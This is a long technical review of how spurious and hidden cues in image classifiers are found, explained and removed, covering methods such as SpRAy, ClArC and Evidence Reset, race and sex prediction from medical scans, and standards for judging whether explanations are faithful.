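TCAV is more obviously limited, because it tests only the concepts the user thinks of. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, did not differ significantly between flawed and sound classifiers. An automatic version called ACE cuts images into segments and tests each segment as a possible concept. In a separate check, its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

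The user study gives more direct evidence. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
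|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, which slightly understates the effect of SmoothGrad and TCAV. With either one, the median rating was 4 for the sound classifier and 3 for the flawed one, while people without explanations gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate, but a hesitant user might still deploy the classifier.

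*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. Even if they are, a person looking at them might not notice the cue.

### Finding a repeated cue in thousands of maps

Adebayo and colleagues' test without the cue is difficult because the user's images contain nothing suspicious to highlight. But a classifier can only learn a cue that occurs in its training images, and someone with access to those images can search all of their explanation maps together for the cue.

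Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, did this for ImageNet. The title refers to a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic until an investigation in 1907 found that it was reading its examiner's body language. Their search extends Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues had introduced in 2019. It handles one class at a time:

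1. Compute an attribution map for every training image in the class.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
3. Use the links to place every image as a point in a low-dimensional space, so that images with similar maps lie close together.
4. Group the points into clusters and inspect the images in any cluster that lies far from the rest.

If the classifier uses a watermark that always appears in the same corner, the maps of the watermarked images all have a bright spot there. Most people would overlook the spot in a single map, but clustering the maps puts these images side by side. One separate cluster of garbage truck images shared the same watermark. Some carton images had a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and some mountain bike images had a distinctive grey border.

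Anders and colleagues ranked the ImageNet classes by how cleanly their clusters separated, to decide which to inspect first. They checked 103 classes by hand: the top 20, the bottom 20 and 63 chosen at random. The separation score predicted well which of the top 20 classes had a suspicious cue, but it was little better than chance among the others. Some of the lowest-ranked classes also had such cues.

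People also have to decide which clusters matter. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters contained good examples of trunks, while the third showed bare male torsos, which the classifier shouldn't treat as evidence of trunks.

The way the maps are prepared can also hide a cue. For each of the ten handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of that digit's images and trained a separate network. They kept the red, green and blue values of each map separate, because an ordinary heatmap adds them together and loses the colour. The clustering exposed most of the colour cues the networks had learned, but it missed the one for the digit 8, even though that network often misclassified other coloured digits as 8s.

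SpRAy detects differences within a class, so it works best when only some of the images have the cue. If every image in the class has it, as with the file format of the generated review photographs, there are no images without the cue to compare them with.

### Removing the cue from the model

After finding a cue, Anders and colleagues changed the classifier in one of two ways. The first method, A-ClArC, adds the cue to images of all classes and continues training. A watermark that appears on every kind of object no longer helps to identify cartons, so further training should make the network rely on it less.

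The second method, P-ClArC, needs no retraining. As in TCAV, a linear classifier finds the direction v, of length 1, that separates images with the cue from images without it in one hidden layer. The method then replaces the layer's activity x with

x − v(v·x) + v(v·z)

where z is the average activity for images without the cue. If v is (1, 0), z is (0.2, 4) and an image with a watermark gives (3, 5), the result is (0.2, 5). The watermark's component returns to its usual value and the other one stays the same. This assumes that nothing else the classifier needs lies in the same direction.

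In the coloured-digit experiment, the original networks were about 99% accurate on normal test images, but some fell to around 10% when every test image had the colour. After further training with A-ClArC, all of them were nearly as accurate on the coloured images as on the normal ones.

The gains from A-ClArC on ImageNet varied by cue. Anders and colleagues compared it with the same amount of ordinary extra training, testing a VGG16 network on 100 classes with the cue pasted onto every validation image. A-ClArC clearly helped with the Chinese watermark. It helped most with a pattern of puzzle pieces in the class "jigsaw puzzle", where accuracy fell sharply after ordinary training but recovered to about 50% with A-ClArC. This pattern is arguably part of what makes something a jigsaw puzzle, so it may not be spurious. Accuracy on the original images did not visibly drop.

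A-ClArC made almost no difference for the garbage-truck watermark, because pasting the watermark onto every image had barely affected the original network. The maps had highlighted the watermark strongly, so a real cue can be strongly highlighted without having much effect on accuracy.

Anders and colleagues also applied A-ClArC to hidden layers, where it greatly improved accuracy for all four cues tested. But they used the same direction v to add the cue in both training and testing, so the result shows only that the network ignored v, which may not represent the cue accurately. For a coloured pattern on ocarinas, the maps suggested that the network still used part of the pattern.

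Both methods require the user to know the cue in advance. The user needs images labelled by whether they contain the cue, along with a cut-out copy of it or a direction that represents it. To remove the cue at a hidden layer, the user must also choose the depth. The puzzle pattern was easiest to remove at the input, while removing the heads of mannequins wearing stoles required a much deeper layer.

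### Erasing a cue partway through the network

*Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) examines how depth affects the removal of a cue, using two datasets in which the cues and their locations are known. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. UrbanCars shows city and country cars with two cues, the background and an extra object, and each matches the car type 95% of the time.

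For each image, Wang and Lu make a copy without the cue. For example, they move a waterbird from water to a land background, leaving the bird's own pixels unchanged. The cue's effect is the difference between the two images' class scores. By definition, replacing the water before the photograph enters the classifier removes this effect completely. Wang and Lu ask what happens if the replacement is made later, inside the network.

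They run both images through the same classifier and record the activity at each layer. Then they return to the original image, stop at one layer, and overwrite the activity at the background's positions with the activity from the copy. The bird's positions keep their original activity. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the procedure starts afresh for each layer. Withdrawability measures how much of the cue's effect this removes:

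W = (original score − score after overwriting) / (original score − score without the cue)

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 6 with the water and 2 without it. If overwriting an early layer lowers the score from 6 to 2.4, the replacement has removed 90% of the water's effect, so W = 3.6/4 = 0.9. If overwriting a later layer lowers the score only to 5.6, then W = 0.4/4 = 0.1.

Locality is the share of the total difference in network activity between the two images that occurs at the cue's original positions. For a background cue, if the differences at a layer add up to 50 and 40 of that is in the background, locality is 0.8.

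Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on image pairs where removing the cue lowered the score by at least 0.5. For most pairs, locality fell first. The cue's influence spread to other positions, but overwriting the original positions still removed much of its effect. In later layers, withdrawability (W) also fell, meaning that overwriting the original positions removed less of the effect. Wang and Lu call it "lock-in" when W stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. Lock-in occurred in 86.2% to 93.1% of pairs, depending on the dataset and network, at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the network.

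Some loss of control is inevitable in the transformer because it computes its score from a separate class token, which the procedure never overwrites. Changing the image patches after the last layer therefore can't affect the score, so the informative result is how early control disappears. Loss of control is more surprising in ResNet-50, which averages its final features over all positions. If control is still lost at that stage, most of the background's effect must come from the positions where the bird is.

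When Wang and Lu enlarged the overwritten region to include the cue's surroundings, lock-in came later but still occurred. A different replacement background gave similar results, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two sets of lock-in depths.

The paper concludes that, in late layers, changing the cue's original location is no longer enough to remove its effect. This is narrower than the subtitle's claim that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". Another method, such as changing more of the network's activity, may still remove the cue's influence.

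### Resetting the cue before lock-in

Wang and Lu also propose a correction, Evidence Reset. A small network takes the image and a mask of the cue as input and selects a layer before the expected lock-in. It is trained to select the layer with the highest (1 − locality) × withdrawability, where the cue has started to spread but can still be removed. A second network replaces the activity at the cue's positions with an estimate of what it would be without the cue. The original classifier stays unchanged.

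The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds on land. The remaining effect is the distance between the corrected prediction and the prediction without the cue, divided by the same distance before correction. GroupDRO is a training method that focuses on the worst-performing group.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, remaining effect | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, remaining effect |
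|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| GroupDRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| Cue removed from the image | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 0.27 | 73.9% | 0.30 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.8% to 96.3% on Waterbirds and from 94.7% to 94.6% on UrbanCars. The fixed-layer method is the fairest comparison because it used the same masks and training pairs. Choosing the layer separately for each image added 2.4 points over that method on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars.

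The remaining-effect figures are harder to trust. By the paper's definition, an uncorrected classifier should score almost exactly 1, but the table lists 0.89 for Waterbirds. Removing the cue from the image should give 0 if it produces the same image as the reference, but the listed value is 0.36.

Wang and Lu also found that the best correction before lock-in gave worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best correction after it. This supports the idea that timing matters, but the second network was trained only on layers before each training image's lock-in, so it may have done worse after lock-in partly because it lacked training there.

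Correcting one cue leaves any others in place. On UrbanCars, resetting only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 68.1%, while the effect of the extra object rose slightly, from 1.00 to 1.05. Resetting the background and then the object raised accuracy to 80.1%.

Evidence Reset can run without a cue-free copy of the image, but it needs a mask of the cue, so someone must already know what the cue is and where it lies. When the mask missed 40% of the background in scattered patches, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 85.4% to 70.7%. Masks that were too large did less harm. The paper doesn't explain why this experiment started from 85.4% rather than the 93.8% of the main results.

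### What a late-layer map can miss

Wang and Lu point out that a map may keep highlighting a cue after the cue's location has stopped controlling the prediction. The reverse could also happen, similar to the leak in the part-based classifiers described earlier. If the effect of the water has moved to the bird's positions by the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM may highlight the bird in a classifier that depends on the water. Wang and Lu didn't test any maps, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

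Occlusion avoids this problem because it changes the image before the network runs. It can still falsely reassure users when the image they test lacks the spurious cue. For example, covering parts of an X-ray that has no hospital tag can't reveal how the classifier would respond to one. Adding a tag and running the classifier again would reveal this, but users would have to think of the tag first.

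## Medical scans: cues that experts cannot name

Networks can predict facts about patients from medical scans even when specialists see no sign of those facts there. Researchers then often have no specific feature, such as a hospital tag, to add or remove.

### Predicting race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social category, not a genetic one. Their main datasets were chest X-rays from three US sources: MIMIC-CXR (53,073 patients), CheXpert (65,400) and Emory (90,518). Smaller datasets covered CT scans, mammograms and other X-rays.

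The table gives the AUC for scoring Black patients higher than others, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Images | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT, whole scan | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | – |
| Mammograms, whole study | 0.81 | – |

The results on other datasets make it unlikely that the networks merely learned one hospital's habits. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached only 0.66, but it used X-rays of 1,296 patients and a network trained mostly on other data.

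Gichoya and colleagues relied on a common belief among radiologists that identifying race from a scan is almost impossible, and did not test any radiologists themselves. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested three radiologists on 480 chest X-rays. They identified sex well, age less well, and race barely better than chance. A simple classifier that used the internal features of CheXzero, a network not trained to predict race, reached an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients. However, the classifier had learned from labelled examples, while radiologists never train for this task. The comparison therefore shows that experts don't already know the cue, but they might be able to learn it.

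### Explanations that turned out too weak

If body size explained how the image networks predict a patient's race, a model given only the body-mass index should predict it nearly as well. Gichoya and colleagues ran this kind of test for several candidate explanations.

| Information the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | up to 0.61 |
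| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |

The researchers also held some of these factors constant. Within groups of similar body-mass index, the image networks still scored between 0.92 and 0.99. On X-rays with no recorded disease, they scored 0.95 for Black patients. The researchers also capped the brightest pixels at 60% of full intensity to remove information about bone density, and networks trained on these images still scored about 0.95. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital also did well.

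This rules out each factor as the whole explanation, but only as hospitals record it. Body-mass index, for example, is one number, whereas an X-ray shows the shape of the chest in detail. One result also fits less well than the others, because a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which could explain the drop, but disease may also contribute more than the labels indicate.

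### Every frequency band is enough, and none is necessary

The researchers next filtered the X-rays and trained new networks on the results. A low-pass filter, which keeps only coarse structure, had little effect on how well the networks predicted race until the images were severely blurred. After a high-pass filter, which keeps only fine detail, the radiologists on the team could not recognise the images as X-rays, but networks still predicted race well from them.

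*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the study's preprint, gives the figures for individual bands of spatial frequency. Larger numbers in the first column mean finer detail, and the AUCs are for White patients.

| Band | Only this band kept | Only this band removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50–75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 100–125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125–150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
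| 10–150 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

A filter can isolate a cue when the network needs one frequency band to make its prediction and can make it from that band alone. In these scans, the network could predict race from almost any band, and removing any one narrow band did not stop it. The bilateral filter that changed what the fake-face classifier used would probably not help, because a network that loses the fine detail can predict race from the coarse structure instead.

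The same problem affects regions of the image. Suppose that nine regions contain independent evidence, and that each alone gives an AUC of 0.80. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, adding up the evidence from all nine gives an AUC of 0.994, and leaving out any one region gives 0.991. Every region would therefore appear nearly worthless in a deletion test, although each is informative.

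When Banerjee and colleagues divided the X-rays into a grid of nine squares, blanking any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks trained on a single square reached 0.87 to 0.88 for the top row, about 0.81 for the middle row, and 0.60 to 0.75 for the bottom row. The published paper somewhat overstates the results for the lower two rows when it describes most single squares as almost as good as the whole image. The cue is widespread but stronger near the top. Hospital markers in the corners probably don't account for this, because the top middle square did as well as the top corners.

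Grad-CAM maps didn't reveal the cue either. Five radiologists examined them and found no consistent anatomical pattern. Covering the highlighted regions lowered the AUC, but Gichoya and colleagues report that it stayed at 0.67 or above. A map could be accurate about every region it highlights and still not show what the cue is, because most other regions contain similar evidence.

### Explanations from how the images are made

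A chest X-ray contains clues about how it was taken. Technicians usually X-ray patients from behind if they can stand, and from the front with a portable machine if they are in bed. The two views differ in the apparent size of the heart and the position of the shoulder blades. If one racial group gets the portable machine more often, the view gives some information about a patient's race.

In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cite Lotter's 2024 finding that such technical factors contribute substantially to race prediction. They also cite Burns and colleagues, who predicted race using only the number of pixels at each grey level. Those counts contain no shapes or positions, so no heatmap could mark the cue. Exposure, image processing and the patient's body all affect grey levels, and their effects can't be separated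 using the counts alone.

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that technical factors were enough, partly because patients within each dataset, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, were X-rayed in the same places and, presumably, by the same processes. The assumption about processes is weak, because one hospital can use different machines for different patients. About 60% of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR come from portable machines.

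Another approach is to ask an AI system to describe in words how two sets of images differ. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a race classifier and selected the X-rays that it labelled "White" or "Asian" with over 95% confidence. Their system wrote candidate descriptions of the differences between small samples and ranked them by how well they separated the full sets. It listed the positions of tubes and catheters for the "White" set and more normal findings for the "Asian" set. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction.

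The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. They did not check whether removing the catheters changed the classifier's answer, and the classifier may not use the differences between two groups of images. Their system's top description was right for 47% of the image sets in their benchmark. It can only propose differences that a language model can describe, so it would miss a cue like the one in the high-pass images.

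*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* gives a clearer result for ultrasound. Networks predicted age and sex accurately from videos of the heart, including videos from other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly, and the experiments traced them to other factors that differ between racial groups in the data. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) argue for a similar explanation for chest X-rays. But race prediction from chest X-rays transfers well, so any technical cause would have to be common to several hospitals. Technical factors probably account for part of the cue, but nobody knows how much of it would remain without them.

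### Does a diagnostic network use the cue?

A network that can predict race when trained to do so may not use race when it diagnoses disease. To measure what a diagnostic network encodes, Sutariya and Petersen trained one on MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and trained a small race classifier on its features. They repeated this with X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs, and with X-rays blanked out except for the lungs and a margin around them.

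| Images | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnosis AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Outside of the lungs blanked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it reduced race prediction on CheXpert with almost no loss in diagnosis. But the reduction was small, and cropping made no difference on MIMIC-CXR. The race classifier was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the drop on CheXpert may only mean that what the classifier learned transferred less well, not that the network encoded less about race.

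Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested more directly whether networks use the patient characteristics they encode. They subtracted from the features of six networks the part that a linear model could use to predict race, then trained new diagnostic classifiers on the rest. Race had been predictable with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict from the features (AUC 0.774), but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.018, about twelve times as much. How strongly a network encodes a characteristic is therefore a poor guide to how much its diagnoses depend on it.

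After the subtraction, a small nonlinear network could still predict race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91, so the result applies only to linear use of race. P-ClArC, which removes a watermark's direction from a hidden layer, has the same limitation. Kim and colleagues also found that diagnostic accuracy differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069 AUC, and that removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow the difference. The difference varied with how common each disease was in each group.

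This weakens the 2022 paper's remark that diagnostic models appear to use their ability to recognise race. Models are less accurate for some groups and can detect race, but the detection need not cause the unequal accuracy. A hospital can measure the inequality by comparing error rates between groups, even if nobody identifies the cue.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

In medical scans, the hidden cue may be worth learning. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites psychophysical evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Poplin and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network could do it with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in a 2020 letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had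 yet replicated the result.

Later networks also predicted sex from retinal images, mostly with lower scores. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) scored 0.93 after training on 175,825 photographs. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021), the scores were 0.80 with photographs of a mixed group of clinic patients and 0.90 with three-dimensional retinal scans.

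One way to find features that people could use is to ignore the network and measure things ophthalmologists already have names for. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* applied this approach to young adults and found that women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities, a more oval optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye), and one artery that ran closer to the centre of vision. A simple statistical model that combined such measurements reached an AUC of 0.78, well above chance but below the best networks, so the networks may also use something else.

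Delavari and colleagues (2023) started from a network instead. They looked through visual explanations of its decisions and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine of the guesses held up on a separate set of images, and five of those nine held up on another new set. Four of the five concerned blood vessels, which were longer and more branched in men, for example. The fifth was a darker area around the optic disc in men, which agrees with the colour difference in the earlier measurements.

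They then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 people without expertise. After training, they improved by 2.63 standard deviations, which is conventionally a very large effect but doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy. If the standard deviation of scores between people were 4 percentage points, the gain would be about 10.5 points.

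This is much better evidence that people can learn from a network than viewers' opinions in the fake-face study. The method could also work with unfaithful heatmaps, because the researchers used them only to form guesses, which they then tested by measuring new images. For the same reason, the study shows how male and female retinas differ but not that the network uses those differences.

### Exaggerating one attribute at a time

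Amplifying a cue makes it easier to notice than a heatmap does. A second system produces versions of the image in which the cue is stronger or weaker, while leaving the classifier unchanged.

Lang and colleagues introduced StylEx for this purpose in 2021. It builds on StyleGAN, the generator behind the fake faces. StyleGAN controls a picture through thousands of numbers called style coordinates, and changing one might widen a pupil or lighten a cat's fur. An ordinary generator isn't trained to represent details that matter only to the classifier, so StylEx uses the classifier's output when training its generator. The generator has to reproduce each image so that the classifier gives the copy the same score as the original.

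StylEx then changes one coordinate at a time, passes the new images to the classifier, and records the average change in the score. It keeps the coordinates with the largest effects and shows each as a pair of images or a short animation. If a coordinate raises the probability of "cat" from 0.40 to 0.65 and its only visible effect is on the pupils, the viewer learns where to look and what changes there.

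*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang et al., 2023) applied the method to classifiers that predicted characteristics such as race, sex and high blood pressure from photographs of the outside of the eye, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. A panel with medical, technical and social expertise discussed each attribute, because a clinician might recognise a sign of disease and someone else a habit or a difference in access to care. The panel's conclusions are hypotheses that still need the kind of testing Delavari and colleagues did.

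Deepfake Caricatures (Fosco et al., 2022) amplifies flaws in manipulated videos. One part of the system learns from people's responses where the visible artefacts are, and another magnifies the video there, so a slight flicker around the mouth becomes an obvious distortion. In the user study, the caricatures greatly improved people's detection of fakes at all viewing times tested, for both attentive and inattentive viewers.

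Viewers may have improved because they saw the original flaw more clearly, or because they learned to answer "fake" whenever a face looked distorted, in which case the caricature works like a warning label. Testing the same people afterwards on unaltered videos would help distinguish these explanations. Because the system learned from human responses, it magnifies flaws that at least some people can already see, and it was not designed to reveal traces that only a classifier detects.

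*Amplifying The Uncanny* (2020) exaggerates what a fake-image detector responds to, without human guidance. The project gradually adjusted a face generator to produce images that the detector rates as more fake. The faces changed from nearly lifelike to almost abstract, and the strongest distortions during this change appeared around the eyes. This suggests that the detector is sensitive to the eyes, but because the generator produces new faces, the distortions may not resemble the faint flaws in its original faces.

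### Is it the classifier's cue or the generator's invention?

Because a generator learns which features occur together, it can mislead viewers. Suppose a classifier responds only to the exposure of an X-ray, and brighter training images happen to show larger hearts. The generator may then enlarge the heart whenever it brightens the image. Viewers would notice the change in heart size and try to explain it, although it has no effect on the classifier.

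Running the classifier on the generated image doesn't reveal the mistake, because the exposure has changed too and the score moves as expected. Researchers have to separate the change in exposure from the change in heart size, for example by brightening a real X-ray without a generator, or by comparing real patients who have different heart sizes but the same exposure.

A generator trained to change a classifier's score may also, like an unconstrained mask search, find an adversarial pattern that nobody can see, and the visible change that accompanies it may be irrelevant. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) describes chest X-rays with altered race, age or disease, and reports that extra training made these alterations more effective. If effectiveness is measured with a classifier, a hidden pattern would score as well as a visible change. Testing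 the images on separately trained classifiers makes this less likely, though adversarial patterns sometimes transfer between networks.

Keeping the altered image closer to the original limits how much invented detail a generator can add. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses only the classifier, with no generator, to calculate the change from "healthy" to "diseased". Its changes are far smaller than those of generative models, but smaller changes are harder to see and more closely resemble adversarial attacks.

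The generator may also fail to reproduce the cue. A compression trace or very fine texture could disappear when the generator copies the image, and then no style coordinate would represent it. A simple check is to compare the classifier's scores for the original and the unaltered copy. A large difference means the copy has lost something the classifier uses.

Expert review is weaker evidence. For *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), radiologists looked at ten healthy X-rays after a generator had shifted them towards each of three diseases, and recorded which known signs appeared. The changes agreed with the main signs of the diseases, which makes them plausible, but a generator trained on X-rays of sick patients could produce realistic signs even if the classifier didn't use them. A classifier with a known shortcut provides a better test, as it does for heatmaps. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals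 by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) reports that its generated X-rays can be used to detect and reduce shortcut learning in a medical classifier.

### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Some cues are too faint or too fine for people to see, such as the one-level pattern in the linear classifier and probably much of the fine detail in the high-pass X-rays. Practice doesn't help if the eye doesn't register the difference. Developers can filter out a spurious cue and retrain the network, or make an informative one visible by raising its contrast, enlarging it or plotting its spectrum.

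Other cues are visible, but people have not learned to use them. Ophthalmologists could see the vessels and colours of the retina but still guessed at chance, and training was enough to make these cues useful. Filtering out such cues would discard knowledge that people could acquire. The remedy is to find a candidate feature, measure it on new images and teach it to people. This would not work for most non-robust features, since many are too faint for training to help.

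A cue can also be spread across the whole image, with each part contributing a little, as with grey levels in an X-ray. A viewer may see the overall difference without being able to mark where it is. Measurements of the entire image, and experiments that change one step in how the image is made, such as the exposure or the view, suit this kind of cue better than heatmaps or deletion tests.

Practice with feedback can help distinguish these cases. If readers improve at ordinary size and contrast, the cue was visible but unfamiliar. If they improve only after magnification or added contrast, it was below the visual threshold. If they improve with whole images but not with small pieces, it is probably spread across the image. The race cue in X-rays may well combine all three, which would explain why no single filter, map or measurement has isolated it.

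## What counts as a human-understandable explanation and how to test it

Researchers apply at least six standards for whether an explanation is understandable, and each can accept a bad explanation or reject a good one. For example, ophthalmologists who learned the sex differences in retinal photographs got better at a task, but nobody showed that the network used those differences.

| Standard | What it asks | Could accept | Could reject |
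|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Can the viewer see the highlighted feature? | A sharp outline of an object the classifier ignores | An accurate map of a pattern one grey level deep |
| Agreement | Does the map match what the viewer expects? | A heatmap on crooked teeth the classifier never used | An accurate map of a cue nobody had thought of |
| Prediction | Can the viewer predict the output on new images? | A rule of thumb that works for the wrong reason | A complete list of the network's weights |
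| Error detection | Can the viewer tell right predictions from wrong ones? | A bare confidence score, which gives no reasons | An accurate map that looks the same in both cases |
| Learning | Does the viewer get better at the task? | A good textbook | An accurate account of a useless shortcut |
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation report what the output depends on? | Grain that nobody can read | A helpful story unrelated to the classifier |

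The first five standards depend on who is looking and under what conditions, while only faithfulness concerns the explanation and the classifier alone. The earlier cases show how an explanation can meet one standard and fail another.

| Case | Passed | Failed or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fake faces, filtered detector's maps | Agreement: most viewers preferred them | Learning: nobody measured it |
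| Review photographs, RISE maps | Faithfulness: largest advantage in the deletion test on edited images | Perception: 195 of 200 maps had no positive evidence to display |
| Mask explanation of the tabby cat | Faithfulness, by its own check: the masked image lost its label | Perception: people could barely see the change |
| FORGrad on ResNet50 | Faithfulness, by score: the plain gradient rose from 0.18 to 0.28 | Faithfulness to a known fine cue: untested |
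| CIFAR-10 images cut to 5% of their pixels | Faithfulness, by one check: the network kept 94.8% accuracy | Perception: people recognised 19.2% |
| Planted cues, SmoothGrad maps | Perception: the maps showed the tag and stripes fairly well | Error detection: the median viewer did not reject the flawed classifier |
| Sex in retinal photographs | Learning: ophthalmologists improved | Faithfulness: nobody tested it |

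A developer who reported only the middle column would have seven successes.

### Faithful or convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers too often conflate faithfulness and plausibility. They write about language models, but the argument also applies to images. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may rely on the prediction for reasons that had nothing to do with it. They think this may be the worst case; an obviously bad explanation would at least make the judge cautious.

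They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement at all. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations wouldn't need them. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, a paper at the AAAI conference in 2026, call this the paradox of explanation evaluation. (Tests with planted cues partly avoid it.)

An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect the model's reasoning.

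That trick works only while users can see the explanation. If they had to predict the model's output on new texts without it, they would learn nothing useful from random highlights. Hiding the explanation makes the test harder to cheat, but a false explanation can still pass. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves by how bright the ground is, and a false map highlights snow. Viewers who learn "snow means wolf" will predict most outputs correctly, but they will be wrong about a wolf on pale sand, which the classifier recognises because the ground is bright.

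Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful or not. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input where it misrepresents the model. Measuring faithfulness by input matters most for hidden cues, because a method could be faithful on 95% of images and fail on the 5% that carry a watermark.

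An explanation must be able to fail any test used to measure it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns written explanations of models, makes this a condition of any check. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an objection by Leavitt and Morcos that heatmaps often build intuition without making a testable claim. For example, "covering the face will halve the score" is much easier to refute than "the classifier looked at the face".

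### Simplify the explanation or change the model

One reason to filter explanations is that nobody can read a complete one. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, note that a list of all a network's parameters would be entirely faithful but useless to a person. They expect the most useful explanations to give up some completeness for clarity. Filtering can also remove noise and artefacts that were never evidence.

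Ilyas and colleagues made the opposite criticism, that cleaning up a visual explanation hides features the network uses. They are right whenever the filter removes any of these features and not just noise.

Changing the model is meant to avoid the charge, since a simple map of a simple model hides nothing. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars tried this by filtering the training images. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, change the architecture instead, so that the explanation produces the prediction. Their networks, called PiNets, compute a class score as

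score = a + Σ cᵢ(x) · zᵢ

where zᵢ is the value of pixel i and a neural network chooses the coefficient cᵢ(x) after looking at the whole image x. The coefficients are the map. On artificial images of simple shapes, well-designed PiNets located the relevant shapes about as well as Grad-CAM or better.

The contributions in a map can sum exactly to the network's score and still mislead. Suppose an image has four patches, each with brightness 0.5. The network detects an invisible trace, gives the mouth patch a coefficient of 8 and gives the other three 0. The map attributes the whole score, 8 × 0.5 = 4, to the mouth, even though the coefficient is 8 because of the trace.

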